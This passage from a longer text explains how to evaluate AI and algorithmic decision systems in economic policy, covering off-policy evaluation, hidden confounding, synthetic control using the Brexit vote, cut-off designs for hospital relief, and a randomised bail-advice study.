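| Wrong predictions | 4 | 5.2 |

The doubly robust estimator's protection against one wrong input applies only to its average error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests the estimator in a simulated programme of home visits to families, giving it correct outcome predictions but wrong decision probabilities. Over 500 repetitions, its average error was only 0.08, but its typical error was 6.4, compared with 0.76 when both inputs were right. An evaluator with one history gets only one estimate, which can be far off even when the average error is small.

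All three methods assume that an action has the same effect whoever takes it, and that the record includes everything that influenced both the decision and its result. They also assume *overlap*, meaning that the past decision-maker sometimes took the actions that the system would take.

### One match in 256

Interest rate changes take a year or two to affect the economy, so a fair test of a monetary rule needs a sequence of decisions. Suppose that each quarter the central bank had a one-half chance of choosing the same action as the system, independently of its earlier choices. The probability of it matching the system for eight quarters in a row would be 1/2⁸, or 1/256. Forty years contain 20 non-overlapping eight-quarter sequences, so the expected number that match the system's choices throughout is 20/256, or about 0.08.

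The chance of finding no match is about 92%. Every weight is then zero, so the estimated loss is also zero, the best possible score, whatever system is being judged. If one sequence matches and its loss was 5, it gets a weight of 256, and the estimate is 256 × 5/20 = 64. The method is right on average only because a rare estimate that is far too high balances many that are far too low. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. With one match, it returns 5, which is the loss from that single sequence, and with no match it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

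The *effective sample size* is the number of independent, equally weighted observations that would carry the same information. Evaluators usually calculate it from the weights as (Σw)²/Σw². Before seeing the data, they can approximate it by dividing the number of sequences by one plus the variance of the weights, which in this example gives the expected number of matches:

| Length of sequence | Separate sequences in 40 years | Chance of a match | Variance of the weight | Effective sample size |
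|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 160 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 80 |
| 2 quarters | 80 | 1 in 4 | 3 | 20 |
| 4 quarters | 40 | 1 in 16 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 8 quarters | 20 | 1 in 256 | 255 | 0.08 |

An evaluator would need 512 years of data to expect one matching eight-quarter sequence. If sequences can overlap, there are 153 of them, with 0.6 expected matches, but neighbouring sequences share most of their quarters, so they are far from independent evidence.

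Many more sequences match when the rate of agreement is higher. If the bank took the system's action 90% of the time, 43% of the sequences would match, or between eight and nine of the 20. But such a system differs little from the bank, so there is less to learn from evaluating it. If a bank always responded to the same data in the same way, its record would give no information about any other response, however long the record was.

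An estimate from a small log can look more reliable than it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists the weights for 12 sequences of four decisions about replacing an engine, each originally made with even odds. Only one sequence matched the evaluated rule throughout. It got a weight of 16 and alone determined the estimate, which was 2.97 against a true value of 2.05. In the home-visiting simulation, the exact variance of the weights rose from 2.8 for four decisions to 5.8 billion for 64. When the variance was instead estimated from 100,000 simulated sequences, it came out lower for 64 decisions than for 32, though the true variance can't be. The sequences with the largest weights were too rare to appear in the sample. An evaluator can therefore see weights that vary little because the log is missing the sequences that would most affect the estimate.

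The problem shrinks if a short list of current conditions, such as inflation, unemployment and the interest rate, contains everything about the past that affects the future. The evaluator can then weight each situation by how often it would arise under the system, without matching the whole sequence of events that led to it. In the same simulation, the variance of these weights rose from 0.13 for four decisions to only 6.28 for 64. For an economy, the list would have to include expectations, debts and half-finished investment projects, and the evaluator would have to estimate how often the system would produce each combination of conditions.

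### Situations that never arose

Even when the past decision-maker took the same actions that a system would take, the records may be inadequate because the system can create situations that the decision-maker never reached. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* tests how much this matters with a simulated firm that can offer discounts to 40 customers in turn. Each discount leads later customers to expect one, so heavy discounting damages future sales. The evaluator must rank six pricing policies using a log of 500 sequences of 40 customers. The best policy, which charges most customers the full price, is worth 3.95, and the worst is worth 3.61.

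The simulation compares three kinds of log. One comes from a firm that chose every discount at random, another from a firm that followed a single short-sighted policy with some random variation, and the third from a firm that had used seven different policies over time. A rank correlation of 1 means that the estimates put the six policies in the right order:

| Log | Rank correlation, fitted values | Rank correlation, doubly robust | Rank correlation, weighting |
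|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| One policy | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| Seven past policies | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

The fully random log had perfect overlap in actions but was useless for ranking the policies. Random discounts average out, so customers in that log nearly always expected a moderate discount. Under the best policy, they usually expected a smaller one, and the policy made three-quarters of its individual pricing decisions in conditions that rarely appeared in the log. The effective sample size for that policy was about 1.5 out of 500. The seven-policy log covered a much wider range of expectations. But for one of the six candidates, a learned system, the effective sample size did not exceed 2 in any log.

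In economics, the closest equivalent to the seven-policy log is a record that spans several central bank chairs with different views. It would contain periods of high and low inflation expectations, which small random variation under a single chair would not produce. But the simulated firm faced the same kind of customers throughout, while banking, trade and technology changed from one chair to the next. An evaluator who pools the periods has to assume that those changes did not alter the effects of policy.

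### Results for short records

Most guarantees in this field assume many independent sequences. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, it is enough for the number of sequences to grow with the seventh power of their length, whereas exact matching needs exponential growth. This is a large improvement for long sequences, but going from eight decisions to 16 still multiplies the number by 128, compared with 256 for exact matching in the coin-toss example.

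A country has only one long sequence of decisions and outcomes. According to *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an earlier guarantee could become more certain only with more independent sequences, however long each was. The paper's own guarantee also becomes more certain as a fixed number of sequences grows longer. This suits macroeconomics, but the result describes only what happens as the sequences grow without limit, and extra decades of data help only if the economy keeps working in the same way.

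Evaluators can also supplement a short record with simulated data. *PERRY* (2025) starts from 60 logged sequences in an inventory problem and 200 in a medical one, adds between 20 and 500 times as many generated sequences, and corrects for errors in the generated data. Its estimates improved as the number of generated sequences rose. Forty years of monetary policy contain only 20 sequences, a third as many as the smaller log. The generated sequences come from a model, so the estimates again depend partly on equations, which off-policy evaluation was meant to avoid.

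When data are so scarce, an accurate margin of error matters more than the estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a wide interval as a finding that the data support no confident claim about the policy. Accurate intervals are still difficult to calculate. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the methods for calculating them as "relatively underdeveloped", and *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that nearly all of these methods assume a policy fixed in advance. That assumption fails if developers trained the system on the same record that the evaluator uses.

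### Information missing from the record

Members of a rate-setting committee talk to bankers, hear rumours and form impressions that nobody writes down. Suppose they hear warnings of trouble this way in half of all quarters. The committee cuts its rate 75% of the time after a warning and 25% of the time otherwise. A recession follows 70% of quarters with a warning and 30% of quarters without a warning, and the rate has no effect on whether a recession happens.

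Three-quarters of the cuts then follow a warning, so a recession comes after 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% of them. The same calculation gives 40% for quarters without a cut. An evaluator who cannot see the warnings would conclude that cutting rates raises the risk of recession by 20 percentage points, and would favour a system that never cuts. A longer record would make the evaluator more confident without correcting the error. None of the three estimators can correct it either, because the record omits the warnings.

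These numbers come from an example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, in which the hidden factor is engine quality. Once that quality is recorded, averaging over good and bad engines removes nearly all of the error.

The survey's simulation of confounded pricing compares several remedies. A shop decides whether to offer promotions to customers, and does so more often when their mood, which the record omits, is good. A promotion really moves a customer one stage closer to buying 61.5% of the time. Working through the simulation's design shows that the uncorrected figure would be about 68% at the strongest confounding. With 2,000 customers per run and 20 runs, the survey finds that:

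- adjusting for recorded market conditions, which account for the link between mood and sales, removes the error;
- following the effect through an intermediate step, here the marketing messages that promotions set off, also removes it;
- using a cost change that affects promotions but not customers leaves little error on average, but the estimates vary widely;
- using two rough indicators of mood also leaves little error, with moderate variation.

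Each remedy works because the author built the simulation to satisfy its conditions. For monetary policy, market prices are probably the most promising substitute for the missing information, since traders pick up many of the same rumours. But nobody can check from the record alone whether traders pick up all of them.

### Limits on what is hidden

An evaluator who cannot rule out hidden information can assume a limit on its influence. In the recession example the committee cut in half of all quarters, so the recorded odds of a cut were 1 to 1. After a warning they were really 3 to 1, and otherwise 1 to 3, so the hidden information changed them by a factor of 3. The evaluator does not know that factor, but can try several and calculate the highest and lowest recession risk compatible with each:

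| Largest assumed change in the odds | Recession risk if the bank always cuts | Recession risk if it never cuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 50% to 67% | 33% to 50% |
| 3 times | 40% to 73% | 27% to 60% |

The ranges begin to touch at a factor of 1.5. If hidden information had at least that much influence, the data no longer support the claim that cuts cause recessions. This helps even when the true factor is unknown, because people familiar with the committee can judge whether a factor of 1.5 is plausible.

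Over a series of decisions, the ranges soon become too wide to use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reviews work by Namkoong and colleagues (2020), who limit how far the odds of a decision can differ between any two hidden situations. In the recession example, that ratio is 9. In their medical applications, they could still draw conclusions up to a ratio above 5 if hidden information could have affected only one decision. If it could have affected every decision, the ranges were too wide to be useful at a ratio of only about 1.5, and they widen exponentially with the number of decisions. An evaluator could therefore examine one suspect decision, such as an emergency cut after a private call from a failing bank, but not eight quarters of ordinary committee meetings.

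Kallus and Zhou (2020) derive bounds for decisions that continue indefinitely, and show that these bounds are as tight as the assumptions allow. They assume that, given the current recorded conditions, the hidden factor does not depend on what came before. This assumption would often fail, because a committee's private worry about a weak banking system, for example, could last for years.

### What would have happened in one particular episode

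After a recession, people want to know whether the system would have prevented it, as well as how the system performs on average. Buesing and colleagues (2019) give a method for answering the first question. The evaluator infers the luck that must have produced the observed events, replaces the old rule with the new one, and replays events with the same luck. The reruns in the previous section, which carried over each year's residual, are a simple version of this method.

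When the outcome is a category, such as recession or no recession, it may be impossible to work out what part luck played. Suppose the risk of recession is 50% whether or not the bank cuts its interest rate, and that it cut and a recession followed. In one model, half of all quarters lead to recession whatever the bank does and the other half never do, so this recession would have happened anyway. In another, half of all quarters lead to recession only if the bank cuts and the other half only if it doesn't, so holding the rate would have prevented this recession. Both models predict a 50% risk under either policy, so no experiment could tell them apart.

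Oberst and Sontag (2019) settle such cases by assuming that a different action can change the outcome only if it makes the new outcome more likely relative to the one that occurred. Here the action changes no probabilities, so the recession would have happened anyway. The assumption seems sensible, but data cannot confirm it. The two models agree on averages, so the choice between them does not affect a comparison of rules over many episodes, but it does affect any inquiry that blames or credits a system for a single episode.

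### Propensity scores for the Federal Reserve

*Semiparametric Estimates of Monetary Policy Effects*, by Angrist, Jordà and Kuersteiner, applies importance weighting to actual Fed interest-rate decisions. It estimates a *policy propensity score*, the probability of each possible change in the Fed's target rate given what was known beforehand. The predictors include the price of federal funds futures the day before the announcement, past decisions and a few economic variables. Each decision's weight is one divided by its estimated probability, so a rise with a 10% chance gets a weight of 10, and a decision to hold with an 80% chance gets 1.25. The difference between the weighted average outcomes after rises and after holds estimates the effect of raising the rate instead of holding it.

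The method drops decisions with an estimated probability below 2.5%, each of which would otherwise get a weight above 40. It then uses a regression to remove any remaining link between the weights and the predictors. It requires a model of the Fed's decisions but not of the economy, so it doesn't assume that a rate cut has the opposite effect of an equal rise.

Rate rises slowed the economy, reducing employment and, to a lesser extent, inflation, while rate cuts had much weaker effects. This difference appeared both in data ending in mid-2005 and in data running through 2010, which included the financial crisis. If this is right, an evaluator who assumes that rises and cuts have equal and opposite effects will overrate a system that relies on cutting rates to end slumps.

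Angrist and colleagues avoid the problem of one match in 256 by weighting a single decision at a time. They estimate what happened after the Fed made one unexpected move and then behaved as usual. They point out that this identifies the effects of different decisions within one policy regime, not the effects of changing the regime. Their estimates could help judge an AI system's advice for the next meeting, but not what would happen if the system took over the Fed's decisions.

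The main assumption is that, once the evaluator accounts for the previous day's market prices, the rest of the decision is unrelated to where the economy was heading. The short gap between the prices and the decision makes this more credible, and some of its implications can be tested. For example, among decisions with the same propensity score, the Fed's choice should be unrelated to economic variables that the model left out. But if the Fed cut rates because it knew bad news that was not reflected in market prices or the available data, that news could partly explain why cuts appeared to have weak effects.

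### Learning from a single time series

*Policy Choice in Time Series by Empirical Welfare Maximization* (Kitagawa, Wang and Xu, 2022) uses weighting to choose a rule from one country's history. In the simplest version, policy is either a high or a low interest rate. For each candidate rule, the evaluator calculates the weighted average of results in past periods when policy matched the rule, then picks the rule with the best average. Kitagawa, Wang and Xu prove that, under their conditions, the chosen rule's expected shortfall from the best rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√(T − 1), where T is the number of periods. Halving the shortfall left after 40 years would therefore take about 120 more years.

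They avoid the exponential loss of data by assuming, in the simplest version, that only this period's policy and the last one's affect the outcome. If each of the two choices was equally likely every quarter, any particular pair of consecutive choices would occur about 40 times in 40 years. The assumption suits policies with quick effects, and they apply it to Covid-19 restrictions. It is hard to defend for interest rates that take two years to affect inflation.

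Past results are also a useful guide only if the future is similar enough to the past. In an example based on a standard model of inflation and output, Kitagawa and colleagues show that the effect of a high or low interest rate depends on how long people expect the policy to last. Results from a central bank that usually reversed its moves quickly may therefore mislead anyone judging an AI system that would reverse them more slowly.

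Deliberate randomisation removes the need for many of these assumptions. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) develops tests for experiments on a single time series, partly inspired by a financial company that had compared two ways of trading futures. The tests compare the actual result with the results that other random assignments would have given if the policies had the same effect. For example, if a coin toss decides between two policies in each of eight quarters, there are 256 equally likely sequences. If the policies have the same effect, the outcomes would have been identical under every sequence, so the evaluator can calculate the apparent advantage of one policy for each. If the actual sequence gives the largest advantage of all 256, the probability of so strong a result by chance is 1/256, or 0.4%.

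This calculation uses only the known odds of the coin, so it does not depend on the economy being stable or the quarters being independent. The same eight quarters can therefore provide good evidence that two policies have different effects, even though they almost never match a given system's plan. They cannot show which rule would do better over many years.

### Recording probabilities and randomising decisions

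No central bank records how likely it was to choose each option, so Angrist and colleagues had to estimate those probabilities. If a learned system chooses by a random draw from stated probabilities, its operators can log its inputs, its version, the probability of every option and the option drawn. The evaluator then knows the weights exactly, and there is no hidden confounding because nothing outside the log influenced the choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that YouTube keeps records of this kind and uses them to correct its training.

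Human overrides bring the confounding back. If a committee rejects the system's recommendation when members have heard something worrying, the decisions that go through are no longer random. The log would need to include each recommendation, any override and the reason for the override.

Random moves in the interest rate also add to the loss, and they yield information slowly. Suppose that in the economy of Red, the imaginary policy-maker from earlier sections, a coin toss each quarter sets the interest rate half a point above or below the one Red's rule prescribes, so that rates in the two groups of quarters differ by 1 point. This raises the expected loss by about 0.007, or 0.8%. The 1-point difference changes output by 0.148, while cost-push shocks of typical size one move it by 0.222. The effect on output would reach twice its standard error after 36 quarters, or nine years. The effect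 on inflation is only 0.074 and the noise is 0.889, so the same precision would take 576 years.

Smaller steps do not reduce the total extra loss needed to get the same information, because the extra loss and the information gained per quarter are both proportional to the square of the step. Halving the step to a quarter of a point either way cuts the extra loss per quarter to a fourth, but raises the time needed for the output result from nine years to 36. A real economy has more kinds of shock than Red's, and slower effects, so the true waiting times would probably be longer.

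Some decisions can be randomised with almost no harm. Central banks usually move rates in quarter-point steps, and the system's preferred rate will often fall between two of them. If it is exactly halfway between 4% and 4.25%, either choice misses by an eighth of a point, so tossing a coin between them adds nothing to the loss. Comparing what happened after many such tosses would show the effect of a quarter-point difference in close calls, but this would take a very long time.

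Recorded randomisation also helps to compare a system with a similar one. Suppose that the first system takes its preferred action 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time. If the second system would choose the alternative in only one of eight quarters, a recorded eight-quarter sequence matches its choices with a probability of 0.9⁷ × 0.1, or about 5%, so 20 sequences yield about one match. If the second system would always choose the alternative, only one sequence in 100 million would match.

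Even a well-run experiment with far more decisions can be inconclusive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a 42-day trial of a phone app that, at up to five moments a day, suggested physical activity with a known probability of 0.6. The analysis covered 37 people, so there were at most 7,770 decisions. Sending suggestions only when people were at home or work appeared to add about 55 steps in the following half-hour, compared with sending none, but the 95% range included zero.

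The method suits policies that consist of many small, separate decisions. Suppose a tax authority audits a random 2% of the 100,000 returns that its current system rates as safe. Each of those 2,000 audits represents 50 returns, and the authority can use them to estimate what a new system would have found among the returns that the old one did not select. One audit rarely affects the next, so the weights do not multiply. However, the authority must carry out 2,000 audits that the current system rates as not worth doing, and these cause some inconvenience to honest taxpayers.

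## Finding a comparison group after the fact

Governments rarely randomise their decisions or record how likely each option was to be chosen, but an evaluator may still find a comparison group among countries, periods or people that a system's decisions did not apply to. If one country starts to follow an AI system's advice on interest rates, others that still rely on committees may show what would have happened without it. If a tax authority's system selects firms for audit, the firms it narrowly passed over may serve as the comparison group. The evaluator has to argue that both groups would have fared the same without the system's decisions, and data can only partly support that argument.

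### A weighted average of other countries

No country is an exact match for another, but a weighted average of several may come close. In the *synthetic control* method, the evaluator first chooses a donor pool, the countries that did not adopt the policy and could form part of the comparison. A computer then finds the weights that minimise

Σ_t (Y_t − Σ_j w_j Y_jt)²

over the years before adoption. Y_t is the adopter's outcome in year t, Y_jt is the outcome in donor country j, and w_j is that donor's weight. Weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Researchers usually match other traits too, such as the share of investment in GDP.

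Suppose Country A hands its interest-rate decisions to a system at the end of year 3, and the outcome is the unemployment rate:

| Year | Country A | Donor B | Donor C | Donor D | Half B, half C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | −2 |

An equal mix of B and C reproduces A's record before the change, so D gets no weight. By year 5, unemployment in the mix has risen to 7% while A's is still 5%, so the estimated effect is −2 percentage points. Someone who looked only at A would have seen no change in unemployment and concluded that the system had no effect.

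A mix that tracks a country through twenty years and a few recessions is much less likely to be a coincidence than one that matches it for three years. Sometimes no good mix exists. If unemployment in A had always been higher than in every donor, for example, no weighted average of the donors could match it, and the evaluator should abandon the method rather than accept a poor fit.

### Placebo tests

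Even a good mix will eventually drift from the real country, so the evaluator needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. In a placebo test, the evaluator pretends that each donor adopted the policy on the same date, builds a mix for it from other countries, and measures its gap. Some countries are hard to match at any time, so researchers usually divide the typical gap after the date by the typical gap before it. They then rank the real adopter's ratio among the others.

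With 19 untreated donors and the adopter, there are 20 countries to rank. If the adopter comes first, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%, and it cannot be lower, however large the effect. If one donor ranks higher because of some unrelated upheaval, the p-value doubles to 10%. A p-value of 1% would take 99 donors, and the OECD has only 38 members. Longer records can improve the fit, but they don't lower the minimum p-value because they don't add countries.

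The 5% is the chance that a country picked at random would rank first. Governments do not adopt policies at random, so the figure shows how unusual the gap is but does not show that the policy caused it.

### The output cost of the Brexit vote

The UK's vote in June 2016 to leave the European Union suits this method unusually well because the result was a surprise and no other country held such a vote. *The Economic Consequences of the Brexit Vote* (Born, Müller and colleagues, 2017) compared the UK with a "doppelganger", a mix of economies that had followed the same growth path, and estimated a loss of 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2017. An update, *£350 million a week* (Born, Müller and colleagues, 2018), estimated a loss of about 2% by mid-2018.

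The final version of *The Costs of Economic Nationalism* (Born, Müller and colleagues, 2019) put the loss at 2.4% by the end of 2018. According to its online appendix, it used data from 23 OECD countries starting in 1995, which gave 86 quarters to match. The data came from a November 2018 release, so at least the last quarter must have been a forecast.

The mix of countries looks odd because the weights are chosen to track past British growth and need not make intuitive sense. In a variant that matched traits such as trade and investment over the year before the vote, the doppelganger was 63% United States, 13% Hungary, 11% Japan and 7% Italy, with small shares of New Zealand and Iceland. Its exports made up 28% of GDP, the same as the UK's, but it invested 21% of GDP, compared with 17% for the UK.

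In the placebo tests the UK ranked first of 24, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or 4.2%, the lowest possible with 24 countries. Born and colleagues also restricted the donors to countries more like the UK, leaving out Luxembourg and the economies of southern and eastern Europe, and the estimated loss fell from 2.4% to 1.7%. This pool has only 17 donors, so the p-value could not have been below 1/18, or 5.6%, even if the UK had ranked first. An evaluator who insists on similar donors may therefore be unable to meet the usual 5% standard.

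Another of their tests compares periods instead of countries. It checks whether the UK diverged more from its doppelganger in the ten quarters after the vote than in ten-quarter stretches before it. The earlier data contain 77 such stretches, but they overlap so heavily that one can pick at most eight that share no quarters.

Events elsewhere may have affected the estimate. If the American tax cut at the start of 2018 raised growth in the United States, it also raised the doppelganger's growth and made the British loss look larger. The Bank of England cut its interest rate in August 2016 to limit the economic damage from the vote. If the rate cut worked, the vote itself did more harm than the gap shows, because the gap combines the effects of the vote and the response to it.

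The UK was still a member of the EU throughout this period. The published abstract of *The costs of economic nationalism* puts the loss at 1.7% to 2.5% and attributes much of it to lower expectations of growth. Handing monetary policy to an AI system could likewise affect an economy before the handover, so an evaluator would have to date the change from its announcement. The gap between the economy and its comparison group would then reflect the public's opinion of the system as well as the quality of its decisions.

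### Neighbours, other reforms and crises

Synthetic control assumes the policy did not affect the donors. Suppose Country A's system cuts interest rates, which weakens the currency and raises A's output by 1%. Part of that gain comes at the expense of exporters in Country B, where output falls by 1%. If B makes up half of the mix, the mix's output falls by 0.5%, and the measured gain is 1.5%. If B had instead gained 1% by selling more to A, the measured gain would be 0.5%. Leaving out close trading partners avoids this error, but they are often the best matches.

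A government that installs an AI adviser might also change its inflation target or replace senior officials, and the gap between that country and its comparison group would then reflect the combined effect of all these changes. No amount of data from that country can separate their effects if they all began together. The evaluator would need a country that made the same reforms without the AI adviser.

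Countries also tend to change how they make policy when things are going badly. Suppose unemployment is normally 6% in both Country A and its mix of donors, and a crisis raises it to 10% in A alone. The government then brings in a system that has no effect. If half of the excess disappears each year, unemployment falls to 8% and then 7%. An evaluator who sees a 2-point gap between A and the mix after the first year might blame the system for a crisis that began before it was introduced. The evaluator might instead credit the system with a 3-point improvement, because the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1 over two years. A placebo test would not expose either error, because no donor was recovering from a crisis on that date. Donors that went through a similar crisis and kept their old policy would make a fairer comparison, if any exist.

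### Predicting from a country's own past

Sometimes there is no suitable comparison group. The OECD gives the example of a UK carbon tax that applied to all fossil-fuel power plants, which left no untaxed ones to compare them with. It notes that machine learning can then predict what would have happened without the policy. Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2022) made this prediction by combining machine learning with economic theory.

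The theory is that a carbon tax changes how much electricity power plants produce by changing their fuel costs. Coal releases about twice as much carbon dioxide as gas per unit of electricity, so the tax makes coal plants more expensive to run relative to gas plants, as a rise in the price of coal would. A model that has learned how plants respond to fuel costs and demand can predict their output with and without the tax. Abrell and colleagues estimated that the tax lowered emissions by 6.2% between 2013 and 2016, at an average cost of €18 per tonne.

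Comparing two predictions is safer than comparing a prediction with the actual figure. Suppose actual emissions are 100, and the model predicts 103 with the tax and 110 without it. The predictions differ by 7. Subtracting the actual figure from 110 would give 10, but 3 of those units are the model's error.

The estimate assumes that plants respond to a pound of tax as they would to a pound on the price of fuel, and that nothing else changed how they respond. Old British coal plants were also closing under EU pollution rules in those years, so a model that left out the closures could overstate how much the tax cut emissions. The data used to build the model must also include gaps between fuel costs as large as those the tax created. Otherwise, its predictions of how plants would behave are guesses.

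An evaluator can test the model on years before the policy. If a model trained on data up to 2010 is wrong by 5% in 2011 and 2012, when there was no tax, then a gap of 6% after 2013 would be weak evidence of an effect. Accurate predictions for those earlier years would make a later gap more convincing, but something else that changed at the same time as the policy could still have caused it.

Such disturbances make the method risky for judging a central bank. If an AI system had taken over US interest rates in January 2020, unemployment would have risen from under 4% to almost 15% by April, and any forecast based on the previous decade would have made the system look disastrous. A comparison with other countries would have removed much of this error, because the pandemic hit them too.

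### Cut-offs as natural experiments

Systems that handle many cases often produce their own comparison groups. If a system grants a loan to everyone who scores at least 70, applicants who score 69.9 are nearly identical to those who score 70.1, but only the second group gets the loan. Any clear difference in how the two groups fare afterwards is probably due to the loan. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

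Real systems use many inputs, and their cut-offs can be complicated surfaces. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, found a way to use these cut-offs if the evaluator can run the system. For each real case, the evaluator generates thousands of imaginary ones with slightly different inputs and records the share that the system would select. The evaluator drops cases with a share of 0 or 1, which are far from any cut-off, and keeps the rest, where a tiny change could have altered the decision. Among the cases kept, the evaluator compares those selected with those not selected, adjusting for the share. The importance weights of the previous section would fail here because the system never acts at random.

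Narita and Yata applied the method to $10 billion of pandemic relief that the US government gave to hospitals in 2020. The rule was a simple one, not a learned system. A hospital qualified if it met three conditions:

- a score for the share of its patients who were poor was at least 20.2%;
- it provided at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed each year;
- its profit margin was 3% or less.

Each eligible hospital got between $5 million and $50 million, but there was no sign that the money helped hospitals take in more Covid-19 patients. Near the eligibility cut-offs, each extra $1 million was associated with between 1.03 and 4.08 fewer patients, and these estimates were not statistically significant. The result was much the same in every week up to April 2021. Across all hospitals, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more Covid-19 patients in beds, because the money had gone to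 hospitals that already had more of them. Eligibility raised funding by about $14 million on average, so a naive evaluator using the figure for all hospitals would conclude that eligibility allowed a typical hospital to treat about 78 more patients.

The comparison near the cut-offs is much more credible than the naive one because eligible and ineligible hospitals there had similar finances and patient loads, while in the full sample they differed widely. The eligibility figures came from 2018 accounts, so hospitals could not have adjusted them to qualify. Firms or taxpayers who know a system's cut-off in advance might well adjust their figures, so those just above and just below it would no longer be alike.

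But patient numbers are a narrow measure of success. The relief was also meant to keep struggling hospitals open, and this measure would show no effect at a hospital that avoided closure without admitting more patients. The estimate also covers only hospitals close to at least one of the three limits, so it cannot show what the money did for the programme's main targets, which easily met all three conditions. A government could use the estimate to help decide whether to raise the profit limit from 3% to 4%, but it would need evidence about those main targets before abolishing the relief.

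The evaluator also has to choose how wide a band of cases around the cut-off to include. A wider band includes more cases, but they are less alike. In a simulation with 10,000 people, Narita and Yata randomised the decision for 1% of them and let a learned system decide the rest. For several widths of the band, adding people near the system's cut-offs gave more accurate estimates than using the randomised 1% alone. A tax authority that audits a small random sample could therefore improve its estimates by also studying taxpayers near the cut-off for an audit.

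Rounding interest rates to quarter points also creates cut-offs, but a central bank that meets eight times a year would rarely come close enough to one for this method to help.

### Outcomes that only the chosen reveal

A cut-off shows the effect of a decision on borderline cases. Judging whether a system selects the right cases is a different problem, because the outcome is often known only for the cases it selects. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. For example, a tax authority learns whether a return was wrong only if it audits that return, and a bank learns whether a borrower would default only if it lends the money.

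Suppose auditors examined 1,000 tax returns last year and found errors in 400. A new system would have picked a different set of 1,000. The auditors had examined 600 of those and found errors in 270. Nobody has examined the other 400, so the system would have found somewhere between 270 and 670 returns with errors, which could be much worse or much better than the auditors' 400.

The error rate among audited returns may not hold for the returns the auditors skipped. Errors turned up in 45% of the 600 audited returns, and applying that rate to the other 400 gives a total of 450 returns with errors, which would make the system better than the auditors. But the auditors had some reason to skip those 400. They may have known that an odd-looking deduction was normal in a certain trade. If only 15% of the skipped returns contained errors, the total would be 330 and the system would be worse. A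 system that learns only from its own audits has the same problem, because it has no results for the returns it skipped.

### Human, assisted and automated decisions

Most public bodies that use AI leave the final decision to an official, so they need to know whether its advice improves that decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) examines this question in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge either releases the person without a deposit or demands cash bail. A risk score based on age and criminal history recommends one or the other. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases. The design would also suit tax audits or benefit claims.

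The judge can make two kinds of mistake, releasing someone who then commits a crime or demanding bail from someone who would not have. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But randomisation makes it possible to measure how advice changes it, as these invented figures for 1,000 cases in each group show:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 180 | 175 |
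| Released, not arrested again | 570 | 580 |
| Cash bail, behaviour if released unknown | 250 | 245 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. With advice, the judge released ten more of these people, so ten fewer faced unnecessary bail. Advice also prevented five harmful releases, so the judge made 15 fewer mistakes in total, even though the number of unnecessary bail decisions in each group remains unknown.

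This step depends on randomised advice. If the judge had asked for the score only in difficult cases, the two groups would have differed from the start. To use ordinary records instead, researchers must assume that the recorded facts explain who got advice. The method also requires that advice affects people only through the judge's decision, and that advice in one case does not influence the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the last condition more plausible.

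In the real data, advice had no statistically significant effect on either kind of mistake. It did influence the judge, who agreed with the score in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% otherwise. *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference* (Imai, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the underlying counts. The judge released 705 people in each group, so the advice changed which people were released but not how many.

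The experiment had no group in which the score decided alone, so for full automation the researchers could calculate only a range. The counts for the 943 cases without advice show why:

| | Score recommends release | Score recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge demands cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the score disagreed in 284 cases. In 195 of these the judge released the person, so the outcome is known. In the other 89 the judge did not, so nobody knows how the person would have behaved if released. The score could have been right and the judge wrong about all 89, or the reverse, so the difference in their total errors can vary by 178 cases, or 19 percentage points. An evaluator can calculate this range from ordinary records, without an experiment. Randomising the advice helps narrow the range, because the second group of cases also provides information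 about people the score favoured releasing.

Even so, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The judge's decisions were better overall if one unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by a new crime. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any weight they tried. They call these results an illustration because they had only interim data.

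They also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, giving it the same facts about each person that the score used. It too recommended unnecessary bail more often than the judge demanded it. Newer models might do better, and an evaluator could test them on the same 1,891 cases, because the method needs only a recommendation for each case. The range would be wider the more often a model recommended releasing people without bail when the judge had demanded it.

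A central bank could copy the experiment by tossing a coin before each meeting to decide whether its committee sees an AI system's advice. But the committee would remember advice from earlier meetings, and the effects of one decision would still be working through the economy when it made the next. Both problems would make it harder to measure the difference between meetings with and without advice. At eight meetings a year, even ten years would provide only about 40 of each.

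## Testing policy in simulated economies

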